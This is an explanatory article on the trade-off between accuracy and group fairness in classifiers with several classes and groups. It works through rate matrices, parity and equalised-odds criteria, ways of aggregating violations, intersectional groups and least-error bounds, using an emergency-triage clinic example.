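# Trading accuracy against group fairness in classifiers with several classes and several sensitive groups

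## What is being traded off when there are several classes and several groups?

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that assigns each person to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers on group fairness study whether such a rule treats groups of people alike, such as groups that differ by race, sex, age or a combination of these. Making the treatment more equal often makes the classifier less accurate, a tension called the accuracy-fairness trade-off. Most early research concerned yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, but many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of exam grades, disease severity, and COMPAS, a risk tool that scored defendants awaiting trial from 1 to 10.

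Triage is a good example of the tension. Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, and the most widely adopted systems have five levels, according to *Artificial intelligence-driven triage in emergency departments*. Nurses still do most of this sorting, but researchers have begun to test software for it. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* evaluates several large language models on 39,375 patients.

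*Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) examined 418,025 emergency stays at a Boston hospital that uses the Emergency Severity Index, in which level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. Patients aged 18 to 64 died or were admitted early to intensive care in 3.9% of stays, compared with 12.7% for patients aged 80 and over. A nurse who could foresee these outcomes perfectly would therefore put a much larger share of the older patients in the urgent levels. If the hospital required equal shares, the nurse would have to knowingly assign some patients to the wrong level.

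Real nurses gave level 1 or 2 to about 33% of the younger patients and 56% of the older ones, and greater need explains only part of the difference. Among stays without a critical outcome, 31% of the younger patients and 51% of the older ones still received level 1 or 2. Not all of these were errors, since the index also depends on expected resource use. This second inequality, between people with the same outcomes, is hard to remove without loss because the index ranks risk less accurately for older patients. In a random pair of stays from the same age group, one with a critical outcome and one without, the chance that the critical stay had the more urgent level, counting ties as half, was 0.82 for the younger patients and 0.75 for the older ones. Unless the hospital finds better information about its older patients, matching the two groups' error rates may mean sorting the younger ones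 less accurately than it could.

### The three-group example

In a hypothetical example, a clinic sorts patients into three classes: low, medium and high need. The patients belong to three groups of equal size, and the true share of patients in each class differs between groups.

| Group | Low need | Medium need | High need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

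Taken together, each class holds exactly a third of all patients.

### Rate matrices, errors and costs

Write $Y$ for a person's true class, $\hat Y$ for the predicted class and $G$ for the group, with $k$ classes and $m$ groups. The basic object is the rate matrix of one group, which Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, define entry by entry:

$$R^g_{ij} = P(\hat Y = j \mid Y = i,\ G = g)$$

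For people in group $g$ whose true class is $i$, row $i$ gives the share assigned to each predicted class. The diagonal entries are the shares classified correctly, and every other entry is the rate of one kind of mistake. Each row sums to 1, so a group's matrix contains $k^2 - k$ free numbers. That is six per group for the clinic and twenty for a five-level triage scale.

The overall rate matrix is a weighted average of the group matrices:

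$$R_{ij} = \sum_g t^g_i R^g_{ij}, \qquad t^g_i = P(G = g \mid Y = i)$$

The weight $t^g_i$ is group $g$'s share of the people whose true class is $i$, which can be very different from its share of the population. Suppose groups A, B and C make up 20%, 30% and 50% of high-need patients, and the clinic recognises high need in 90%, 80% and 60% of them respectively. The overall rate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the rates for A and C were swapped, the overall rate would rise to 0.81, even though A's rate would be only 60%. The overall rate for a class can therefore be high even when the classifier does poorly on a group that is rare in that class.

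The error rate is the share of all people whom the classifier puts in the wrong class. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, compute it from the diagonals alone:

$$P(\hat Y \neq Y) = 1 - \sum_g w_g \sum_i \pi^g_i R^g_{ii}$$

Here $w_g$ is the group's share of the population, and $\pi^g_i$ is the share of the group that truly belongs to class $i$, as given in the clinic's table. Accuracy is one minus the error rate.

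This measure counts every mistake the same, which is a poor fit for triage. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California and estimated that nurses had rated 3.3% of them as less urgent than they were (undertriage) and 28.9% as more urgent (overtriage). Undertriage delays care for people who are severely ill, while overtriage mostly wastes staff and equipment. Overtriage, the milder mistake, accounts for about 90% of the combined error rate of 32%. Both mistakes were also more common for Black patients than for white patients. By the study's unadjusted counts, overtriage affected 35% of visits by Black patients and 26% of visits by white patients, and undertriage affected 4.0% and 3.1%.

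The usual remedy is to give each kind of mistake its own loss $c_{ij}$ and minimise the expected loss, the sum of $c_{ij}\,P(Y = i, \hat Y = j)$ over all pairs of different classes. If every $c_{ij}$ is 1, the expected loss is the error rate. The loss can also grow with the size of the error. In *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, Putzel and Lee (2022) give the example of predicting when an offender will reoffend, where a prediction of three years is much worse if the person reoffends after one year than after two. They also let the loss depend on the group, so that a designer can give more weight to mistakes about a small group.

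### Three criteria of equal treatment

**Demographic parity** means that every group receives each predicted class equally often. For every class $j$ and every pair of groups $g$ and $h$,

$$P(\hat Y = j \mid G = g) = P(\hat Y = j \mid G = h)$$

**Equalised odds** means that the groups have the same rate matrix:

$$R^g_{ij} = R^h_{ij} \quad \text{for all classes } i, j \text{ and all groups } g, h$$

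Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They worked mainly with two classes, but their general definition covers any number. It requires the prediction to be independent of the group given the true class. As Dentcheva and Tian (2026) explain in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, once a person's true class is known, their group adds no information about the prediction.

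**Equal opportunity**, in the version for many classes that Putzel and Lee use, covers only the diagonals:

$$R^g_{ii} = R^h_{ii} \quad \text{for all classes } i \text{ and all groups } g, h$$

Patients with high need then have the same chance of being classified correctly in every group, and the same holds for patients with medium and low need. The kinds of mistakes can still differ between groups.

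The criteria differ a good deal in how much they tie down.

| Criterion | Independent equations | 3 classes, 3 groups | 5 classes, 3 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (m − 1)(k − 1) | 4 | 8 |
| Equal opportunity | (m − 1)k | 6 | 10 |
| Equalised odds | (m − 1)k(k − 1) | 12 | 40 |

Exact equality is rare in practice, so designers tolerate small differences or, like Alghamdi and colleagues, ratios close to one.

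A perfect classifier for the clinic would satisfy equalised odds, and therefore equal opportunity, because every group's rate matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But it would violate demographic parity because its predicted shares would equal the true shares, which differ between groups. It would give the label "high need" to 20% of group A, 30% of group B and 50% of group C.

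Hardt and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in demographic parity. They add a second, which is that a lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match. In parity's favour, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that equalised odds relies on the recorded true class being correct and can carry forward any bias in it, whereas parity needs no true classes. Such bias could arise in triage, because hospital staff decide who is admitted to intensive care, and these admissions make up most of Nguyen's critical outcomes. If staff admitted one group less readily, that group would appear to need less intensive care.

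The clinic can have both parity and equalised odds only if its predictions are unrelated to patients' need. Under equalised odds all three groups share one rate matrix, so their predicted shares can differ only because their true shares do. Group A has 0.3 more low need than group C, 0.3 less high need and the same medium need, so equal predicted shares require the low-need and high-need rows of the matrix to be identical. Group A also has 0.2 more low need than group B and 0.1 less of each other class. Since the low and high rows are already equal, the medium row has to match them as well. Every patient then has the same chance of each prediction whatever their need, and the clinic is right exactly a third of the time, as it would be by guessing.

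Grazioso and colleagues prove that with two classes, a classifier whose predictions carry any information about the true class cannot meet both criteria when the groups' true shares differ. With more classes it can, provided that its predictions do not reflect the particular differences in need that separate the groups. If the clinic served only groups A and C, for example, a classifier that identified medium need but did not distinguish low from high would meet both criteria. Grazioso and colleagues expect such cases to be very rare in real data, and this classifier would be poorly suited to triage.

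### Why two-class shortcuts fail

A yes-or-no decision usually has one outcome that people want. Hardt and colleagues based their original equal opportunity criterion on an "advantaged" outcome, such as getting the loan, and compared only the people who would repay. Triage has no outcome that is best for everyone, because a patient with a heart attack needs the most urgent level, but giving it to a patient with a sprained ankle wastes a bed. Dentcheva and Tian also note that true and false positives do not exist as such when there are many classes, so there is no single true positive rate. *MIFair* (2026) describes extending the old criteria either by singling out one class or by requiring equality across all of them.

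Sabato and colleagues use small example matrices to show disparities that the weaker extensions allow. In one pair of matrices, for each true class, both groups are equally likely to be assigned to the first class, but the classifier recognises members of the middle class 20% of the time in one group and 50% in the other. Another pair meets the diagonal version of equal opportunity, with 70% of the third class classified correctly in both groups. In one group, most of the remaining 30% are assigned to the neighbouring class, while in the other, all of them are assigned to the first. If the classes represent low, medium and high need, every misclassified high-need case in the second group is treated as low need. This cannot happen with two classes, because there is only one wrong answer for each true class, so equal diagonals already amount to equalised odds.

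In practice, groups differ in the kinds of error they experience. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of behavioural health visits, Hispanic children were more likely than white children to be undertriaged, while Black children were more likely to be undertriaged and also more likely to be overtriaged.

Another shortcut is to collapse the classes into "this one" and "the rest" and apply the two-class measures. Grazioso and colleagues tested this on census data, comparing men with women across three classes built from income and education. The largest difference between matching entries of the two groups' rate matrices was 0.33. When they collapsed the same predictions around the class with low income and low education, the measured difference fell to 0.09. Across their experiments the shortcut understated disparities by up to 0.40, partly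 because they compared the result for one class with the worst result over all classes. An auditor can reduce the understatement by repeating the collapse around each class and keeping the largest difference, which recovers the full 0.33 on the census data. Even so, "the rest" combines several true classes, and differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

Gaps between groups are also harder to repair when there are several classes. With two classes, lowering one predicted share raises the other by the same amount, so closing one gap closes both. In the clinic example, the perfect classifier gives the label "medium need" to 30% of patients in both group A and group C. Suppose the designer moves a tenth of C's patients from high to medium to reduce C's share of high need. That share falls from 50% to 40%, closer to the other groups, but C's share of medium need rises to 40%, which opens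 a gap with A. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the constraints in this setting as coupled.

### What the classifier knows, and how to name a balance

How far a designer can adjust one group's matrix without disturbing another's depends on whether the classifier uses the person's group as an input. An attribute-aware classifier does, and Hiranandani and colleagues take this furthest by assuming a separate classifier for each group. An attribute-blind classifier, the kind Zhang and colleagues study, uses only the other features, so it suits deployments where the group cannot be asked for or was not recorded. Leaving out the group is not enough to make a classifier fair, because other features often reveal it. Hardt and colleagues reject this approach, which they call "fairness through unawareness", for that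 reason. The designer of a blind classifier also still needs group data to compute the rate matrices. Under the same fairness requirement, the best blind classifier is never more accurate than the best aware one, because an aware classifier can always disregard the group.

To compare classifiers, researchers condense the many differences between groups into a single number, the fairness violation, which is zero when a classifier treats the groups alike by the chosen criterion. A classifier is on the accuracy-fairness frontier if every more accurate classifier has a larger violation. With parity as the criterion, the clinic's perfect classifier is on the frontier. A classifier that labels everyone "medium need" has zero violation but is not on the frontier, because other classifiers also give all groups equal shares of each label and make fewer mistakes.

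Designers commonly specify a point on the frontier in one of two ways. The first is a trade-off weight λ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much the fairness violation counts relative to classification error. The designer then minimises (1 − λ) × error + λ × violation. Hiranandani and colleagues use this form, with a weighted misclassification cost instead of plain error. The second is a fairness limit α, the largest violation the designer allows while maximising accuracy.

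## How can unfairness across many classes and groups be put into one number?

A designer who sets a trade-off weight or a fairness limit needs the fairness violation to be a single number, but equalised odds involves many separate comparisons. Each group's rate matrix has $k^2 - k$ free rates, and $m$ groups form $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of differences is

$$(k^2 - k) \times \frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

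The clinic has 18 differences. Five classes and five groups give 200, and ten classes and eight groups give 2,520. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) used a real set of biographies with 28 professions and four groups, which gives 4,536. The differences between A and B and between B and C determine the one between A and C, so the clinic's 18 differences give only 12 independent equations.

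### The maximum and the mean

The simplest summary is the largest difference:

$$V_{\max} = \max_{i,j}\ \max_{g,h}\ |R^g_{ij} - R^h_{ij}|$$

Grazioso and colleagues use this form because they think a system should be judged by how it treats the worst-off group. The main alternative is the mean of all the differences:

$$V_{\text{mean}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)\,m(m-1)} \sum_{g<h} \sum_{i \neq j} |R^g_{ij} - R^h_{ij}|$$

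For demographic parity, the designer compares predicted shares instead of rates. The clinic's perfect classifier then has nine differences:

| Predicted class | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low need | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Medium need | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| High need | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The largest value is 0.30 and the mean is 0.156. With a fairness limit of α = 0.2, the clinic would have to reject this classifier if it measured unfairness by the maximum, but could accept it if it used the mean.

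The maximum does not show how widespread a disparity is. Suppose a classifier labels 35% of group C's high-need patients as low need, compared with 5% in groups A and B, and all other error rates match. For equalised odds, the maximum is 0.30 and the mean of the 18 differences is 0.033. If one error rate for C's low-need patients and one for its medium-need patients were also 0.30 higher than in the other groups, the mean would triple to 0.10 but the maximum would still be 0.30.

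The mean can be small even when a few error rates differ severely between groups. With ten classes and eight groups, if one error rate differs by 0.30 between one group and the other seven, the mean rises by less than 0.001.

Han and colleagues place both on one scale, the generalised mean of the gaps $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary mean. A higher $p$ gives more weight to large gaps, and the result approaches the largest gap as $p$ grows. For the nine gaps above, $p = 2$ gives 0.183. Designers can also combine gaps one way across groups and another way across classes. If the clinic takes the largest gap in each class (0.3, 0.1 and 0.3) and averages those three values, the violation is 0.233.

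Some measures compare each group with the whole population instead of with every other group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) calls this the mean difference, and *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) takes the largest such gap. In the clinic, every label has an overall share of one third, so the largest gap is 0.167, just over half the largest difference between two groups. This approach needs fewer comparisons, but the population average gives more weight to large groups. A group that makes up 90% of the population will always be close to the average, however differently the classifier treats everyone else.

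There is no standard measure. According to *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit uses the highest and lowest values across groups, while LinkedIn's LiFT toolkit uses inequality indices from economics. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) notes that several natural measures agree for two groups but not for more, and that the choice of measure affects whether a weighted objective can recover the whole frontier. Han and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report which rate they compared, whether they used gaps or ratios, and how and why they combined the results across groups and across classes.

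### Differences or ratios

Alghamdi and colleagues use ratios. Their version of equalised odds requires, for every group and every entry of the matrix,

$$\left|\frac{R^g_{ij}}{R_{ij}} - 1\right| \le \alpha$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the overall rate. For demographic parity they compare a group's predicted share with the overall share in the same way. The clinic's perfect classifier gives the label "low need" to half of group A but only a third of all patients. Group A's share is 50% above the average, so α would have to be at least 0.5.

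Ratios reveal disparities in rare outcomes. If a hospital gives its most urgent level to 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is only 0.01, but the first group receives that level twice as often. Shares of 52% and 51% have the same difference and a ratio close to one.

A ratio, however, depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If a classifier is right for 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.99, but the same ratio for the error rates, 1% and 2%, is 0.5. Ratios can also be undefined when rates are zero. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes, so the formula above divides zero by zero for every kind of error.

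### A weight for each pair and each error

Neither the maximum nor the mean takes account of how harmful an error is. Hiranandani and colleagues address this with a weighted sum:

$$V_b = \sum_{g<h} \sum_{i \neq j} b^{gh}_{ij}\, |R^g_{ij} - R^h_{ij}|$$

Each weight $b^{gh}_{ij}$ is zero or positive and applies to one pair of groups and one type of error. In the clinic, a designer might decide that a gap in labelling high-need patients as low need matters ten times as much as any other gap. If the 18 weights add up to 1, the first classifier, which has a gap of 0.30 in this error between C and each of the other groups, has a violation of 0.133. A classifier with an equally large gap in labelling low-need patients as medium need has a violation of 0.013.

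The formula ignores the direction of a gap. A designer can weight gaps between A and C more heavily than gaps between A and B, but the violation is the same whether the classifier makes more mistakes about A or about C. The number of weights also grows with the number of differences, and setting 2,520 of them by hand is impractical. Hiranandani and colleagues propose inferring the weights from people's choices between classifiers.

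### Pooling errors before comparing groups

Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to pool several rates within each group first. For their experiments, Alghamdi and colleagues define **mean equalised odds (MEO)** as

$$\text{MEO} = \max_{i}\ \max_{g,h}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|\text{TPR}_i(g) - \text{TPR}_i(h)| + |\text{FPR}_i(g) - \text{FPR}_i(h)|\Big)$$

The true positive rate $\text{TPR}_i(g)$ is the diagonal entry $R^g_{ii}$. The false positive rate $\text{FPR}_i(g)$ is the chance that the classifier predicts class $i$ for a member of group $g$ who belongs to another class. For each class and pair of groups, MEO averages the gaps between the groups in these two rates, then takes the largest average.

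The false positive rate for a class pools all the other classes, so it depends on how common each of them is in the group. Suppose the clinic's three groups have the same rate matrix, in which 30% of medium-need patients and no low-need patients are labelled "high need". Equalised odds then holds exactly, but the false positive rate is 18% in group C and 11% in group A, because medium need is more common in C among patients without high need. MEO is therefore at least 0.034.

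MEO can also be zero when the groups' errors are very different. For example, suppose each class makes up a third of the patients in each of two groups, and a classifier is right 80% of the time for every class in both. When it is wrong in the first group, it labels low need as medium, medium as high and high as low. When it is wrong in the second, it labels low need as high, medium as low and high as medium. All the true positive rates are 80% and all the false positive rates are 10%, so MEO is zero. Yet the classifier labels a fifth of the first group's high-need patients as low need, and none of the second group's.

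Comparing overall accuracy between groups pools the rates even more, which can hide large differences. In the census experiment by Grazioso and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy differed by only 0.04 between men and women, although one entry of the two groups' rate matrices differed by 0.33.

Comparing one class with "the rest" loses nothing for demographic parity if the auditor checks every class, although Grazioso and colleagues criticise this shortcut for hiding disparities. On the census data, the gaps in predicted shares between men and women were 0.05, 0.32 and 0.27 for the three classes, and the full measure is the largest of these, 0.32.

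The shortcut can also exaggerate unfairness. Grazioso and colleagues used data on university students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated. They trained a separate model to distinguish the enrolled students, about 18% of the total, from the rest. Its largest gap in accuracy between groups was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the original three-class model. Part of that gap came from the new task, since the two-class model tended to predict the large combined class and recognised only 42% of enrolled students.

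The choice of classes and measures could matter legally. Grazioso and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine possible biases but does not specify either. A developer could formally comply by using a two-class test that hides most of the disparity.

### Penalising uneven risk

Dentcheva and Tian do not measure the violation separately but build it into the loss that the classifier minimises in training. For each true class, they first calculate every group's risk $\rho_g$, which can be its average loss or a figure that gives extra weight to the worst losses. They then combine the groups:

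$$\bar\rho + \kappa \sum_g t_g \max(\rho_g - \bar\rho,\ 0), \qquad \bar\rho = \sum_g t_g \rho_g$$

Here $t_g$ is the group's share of the people in that class, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. Only groups with above-average risk add to the penalty. The same method can then combine the classes, which adds a penalty when the classifier does badly on one of them.

If three groups of equal size have risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.033κ. Dentcheva and Tian also write the penalty as a sum of differences between pairs of groups, but the two versions agree only for two groups. For these three groups, the pairwise version gives 0.044κ.

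The combined figure never falls when one group's risk rises and the others stay the same. By contrast, a designer can shrink a plain difference between groups by making the classifier worse for the better-off group. But the combined figure does not show how much of it comes from error and how much from inequality.

Dentcheva and Tian use separate measures to evaluate the trained classifiers. They criticise the commonly used ratio of the lowest group true positive rate to the highest because it ignores every group in between. They add the Gini index, an economic measure of inequality that uses all the groups, and a chi-square test of whether the groups' predictions differ by more than chance would explain. The test cannot replace a measure of the gap's size, since even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample.

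Their results show that these measures can rank the same classifiers differently. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on Californian data to predict whether people had public health insurance, then compared five racial groups in other states. In Illinois, a standard fairness method had a slightly worse ratio than an unadjusted classifier, 0.746 against 0.752. But its Gini index was better, at 0.024 against 0.027, and the chi-square test detected a difference in 10 of 100 runs instead of 22. Their own method raised the average ratio over eight states from 0.747 to 0.819 and left predictive performance almost unchanged. These experiments all had only two classes, so they do not show how well the method works with more.

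### Overlapping and intersectional groups

So far we have assumed, as Hiranandani and colleagues do, that each person belongs to only one group. But a Black woman belongs to both a racial group and a group defined by sex, and a classifier can be fair to Black people overall and to women overall but unfair to Black women.

*Redefining Fairness* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that favours young men and older women over young women and older men. Suppose the four combinations are equally common, and the bank approves 80% of applicants in the two favoured combinations and 20% in the other two. It then approves half of each sex and half of each age group, so there is no gap by sex or by age, but the gap between combinations is 60 percentage points. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and co-authors named this problem **fairness gerrymandering**, after the practice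 of drawing electoral districts to secure a result.

The direct solution is to treat each combination of sensitive attributes, called an intersectional group, as its own group. A classifier that meets demographic parity or equalised odds across all these groups also meets that criterion for each attribute separately, because the rates for women, for example, are averages of the rates for women of each race.

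The number of combinations multiplies with each added attribute. Two sexes and five racial groups make ten combinations, and adding four age bands makes 40. These form 780 pairs, so equalised odds on a five-level triage scale involves 15,600 differences. Many combinations also contain too few people for reliable estimates. Grazioso and colleagues explain that Kearns and co-authors responded by weighting each group's disparity by its size. Weighting makes the measure more stable but can hide severe unfairness to a small group. A gap of 0.50 for 1% of the population counts half as much as a gap of 0.02 for 50%.

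*A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2024) instead corrects scores for one attribute at a time. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while changing the values as little as possible. To correct a person's score for sex, the method finds their percentile among people of the same sex, looks up the score at that percentile for each sex, and averages the two scores, weighted by the size of each group. This gives men and women the same distribution of scores. The method then repeats the process for race. For each attribute, the designer can also choose what fraction of the original disparity may remain.

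In predictions of high income from US census data, this method cut the combined disparity by sex and race from 0.354 to 0.009. The F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, fell from 0.753 to 0.730. Hu and colleagues state that the order of the corrections does not change the final result, but the order does affect who gains along the way. Correcting only for race lowered the average predicted income of women outside the minority group, so they would lose out if the process stopped there.

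This approach has two limits. First, the claim about order relies on a property that holds for single scores, such as a predicted income, but not for several scores at once. A classifier with three or more classes usually produces several scores, one probability for each class. Second, Hu and colleagues define total unfairness as the sum of the disparities for each attribute, which can miss gerrymandering. If the bank's scores followed the same pattern as its approvals, men and women would already have the same distribution of scores, and so would younger and older people. The total would be zero, and the corrections would change nothing.

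### Accuracy and fairness in one score

Wang and colleagues propose **Multi-Fairness Bonded Utility (MFBU)**, which combines the violation with accuracy and compares a fairness method with a crude alternative. They replace a random 10% of the original classifier's predictions with the most common label in the data, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. As the share rises, accuracy and disparity generally fall, and the results form a baseline on a plot of accuracy against fairness.

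MFBU then places each method in one of five categories, ranging from "optimal", where both accuracy and fairness improve, to "regression", where both get worse. A method is a "partial win" if it gives up some accuracy for fairness, or the reverse, but still beats the baseline. The area between its results and the baseline measures by how much. In tests on three datasets, Wang and colleagues' decision-tree method was optimal in 28% of cases and a partial win in 57%.

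These tests had only two classes, and the baseline of giving everyone the same label becomes easier to beat as classes are added. In a loan dataset where 60% of applicants are approved, always predicting approval is 60% accurate. In the clinic, the same approach is right only a third of the time, so even a mediocre fairness method could look good by comparison.

MFBU also has to combine the disparities for several attributes. Wang and colleagues use a weighted distance:

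$$F = \sqrt{\omega_1 F_1^2 + \dots + \omega_n F_n^2}$$

Each $F_i$ is the disparity for one attribute, and $\omega_i$ is its weight. With sex and age as the attributes, the paper's bank example would have a combined disparity of zero. The paper also defines a separate measure that compares combinations of attributes directly, which would give the correct gap of 0.60.

A more basic objection is that the ranking of methods depends on how the score combines accuracy and fairness. Han and colleagues compared four methods for reducing bias on the biographies. They used seven rules in turn to select a version of each method, such as the highest accuracy, or the greatest fairness while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy. They then scored each selected version by its distance from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness. Each method came first under at least one rule.

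Han and colleagues propose measuring the area under each method's whole trade-off curve, which avoids having to select one version of each method. This changed the winner again, because the method with the largest area (44.5, against 44.0 for the runner-up) was not the one whose best version came closest to perfect accuracy and fairness. The area also covers trade-offs that no one would accept in practice, so they suggest restricting it to an acceptable range. They acknowledge that their distance score assumes accuracy and fairness matter equally.

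Whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on the choice of violation. Suppose the clinic replaces a random quarter of the perfect classifier's predictions with "medium need". Accuracy falls from 100% to 83%, and every gap in predicted shares shrinks by a quarter. With the maximum as the violation, the distance from perfection falls from 0.30 to 0.28, so the random changes count as an improvement. With the mean, the distance rises from 0.16 to 0.20. If accuracy and the violation were reported separately, the clinic could see that it was giving up 17 percentage points of accuracy to reduce the largest gap from 0.30 to 0.225, and decide whether that was worthwhile.

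## How much accuracy must be given up at the least?

Suppose a hospital adds a fairness limit to its triage software and accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. Part of this loss may be unavoidable for any classifier that meets the limit using the same information. A better method could recover the rest. To work out the size of each part, the hospital needs to know the lowest error that any such classifier could achieve.

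Some error usually remains even without a fairness limit, since patients with identical records can have different needs. The **Bayes error** is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from the recorded features. The least accuracy that must be given up for fairness is the difference between the Bayes error and the lowest error rate possible under the fairness limit. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, call the discrimination inherent in the data "aleatoric" and the part due to the choice of model or algorithm "epistemic". They measure the epistemic part by comparing a classifier's accuracy with the best accuracy possible under the same limit.

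An "unavoidable" loss of accuracy is unavoidable only with the features available. Wang, Gao and colleagues deleted values at random from two standard datasets, removing 10% of one group's values and 10%, 50% or 70% of the other's. The estimated best accuracy under equalised odds fell as the second group lost more data. Recovering that accuracy would take better records, because no algorithm could do it with the data that remained.

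### From probabilities to labels

In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) derived the lowest possible error under demographic parity for any number of classes and groups. Earlier results covered only special cases, such as two classes, two groups or perfectly predictable classes. Their theorem applies to attribute-aware classifiers that are randomised, meaning they may randomly give different labels to people with identical features.

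The theorem uses optimal transport. When several warehouses hold goods that several shops need, a transport plan lists how much goes from each warehouse to each shop. The plan's total is the sum of each amount multiplied by the distance it travels. The **Wasserstein distance** between the stock and the demand is the smallest total any plan can achieve. If 30% of the goods have to travel a distance of 2 and the rest are already in the right place, the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

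Assigning labels to the people in a group is like shipping goods from warehouses to shops, where the people are the goods, their class probabilities are the warehouses and the labels are the shops.

1. Each patient has a true probability of belonging to each class, given their features and group. For one patient these might be 0.6 for low need, 0.3 for medium and 0.1 for high.
2. The label "low need" corresponds to the point (1, 0, 0). The absolute differences between this point and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) add up to 0.8. Half of that, 0.4, is exactly the chance that the label is wrong.
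3. A classifier that gives a group fixed shares of each label therefore works like a transport plan, and its error rate is half the cost of the plan. The least error with those shares is half the Wasserstein distance.
4. The designer chooses the shares for every group so that no two groups differ by more than the fairness limit α on any label, and so that the total error is as small as possible.

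In symbols, the least error is

$$\text{err}^*(\alpha) = \min_{q_1, \dots, q_m} \sum_g w_g \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} W_1(r_g, q_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |q_g(j) - q_h(j)| \le \alpha \ \text{ for all } j, g, h$$

Here $r_g$ is the distribution of class probabilities in group $g$, $q_g$ lists the share of the group assigned to each label, $w_g$ is the group's share of the population, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. At exact parity all the $q_g$ are equal, and the solution is the set of label shares with the smallest total distance to all the groups, called a **Wasserstein barycentre**. The classifier has to be attribute-aware because each group needs its own transport plan.

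Parity reduces accuracy least when many people are borderline cases. Suppose half of a group's patients have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for low, medium and high need, and the other half have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The most accurate classifier labels everyone "low need" and is wrong 35% of the time. If parity requires the label "medium need" for a quarter of the group, error rises least when all of them come from the less certain half, where each change raises the chance of a mistake only from 0.5 to 0.6. The group's error rate then rises by 2.5 percentage points. Relabeling the same number from the more certain half would add 17.5 points.

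This classifier has to randomize because it relabels only half of a set of patients whose probabilities are identical. Xian and colleagues prove that randomization is unnecessary when probabilities vary continuously. With three classes, fixed Y-shaped boundaries then separate the patients who receive each label.

With two classes and two groups, the same idea reduces to moving a threshold. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the formula

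$$\text{threshold for group } g = \tfrac{1}{2} \pm \frac{\mu}{2 w_g}$$

with a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other. The multiplier μ is the price that the optimisation attaches to the fairness constraint, and it rises as the limit tightens. If μ is 0.1 and the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the larger group's threshold might rise from 0.5 to 0.5625 while the smaller group's falls to 0.25. The smaller group's threshold moves four times as far because changing its share of positive decisions by one percentage point affects fewer people.

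In practice, designers have only estimates of the class probabilities. Xian and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm and prove that its error exceeds the least possible error by at most the average total difference between the estimated and true probabilities. If a patient's true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the estimates are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1, the total difference is 0.1. If that were the average over all patients, the algorithm's error would be at most 10 percentage points above the least possible.

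### The clinic's frontier

In the three-group example, suppose the features reveal every patient's need exactly. Each changed label then creates one mistake, so a group's error is the share of its patients that the clinic relabels. The table gives a solution with the lowest possible error at each limit. Group B keeps its true shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 throughout.

| Fairness limit α | A's labels (low, medium, high) | C's labels (low, medium, high) | Least error |
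|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 6.7% |
| 0 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 13.3% |

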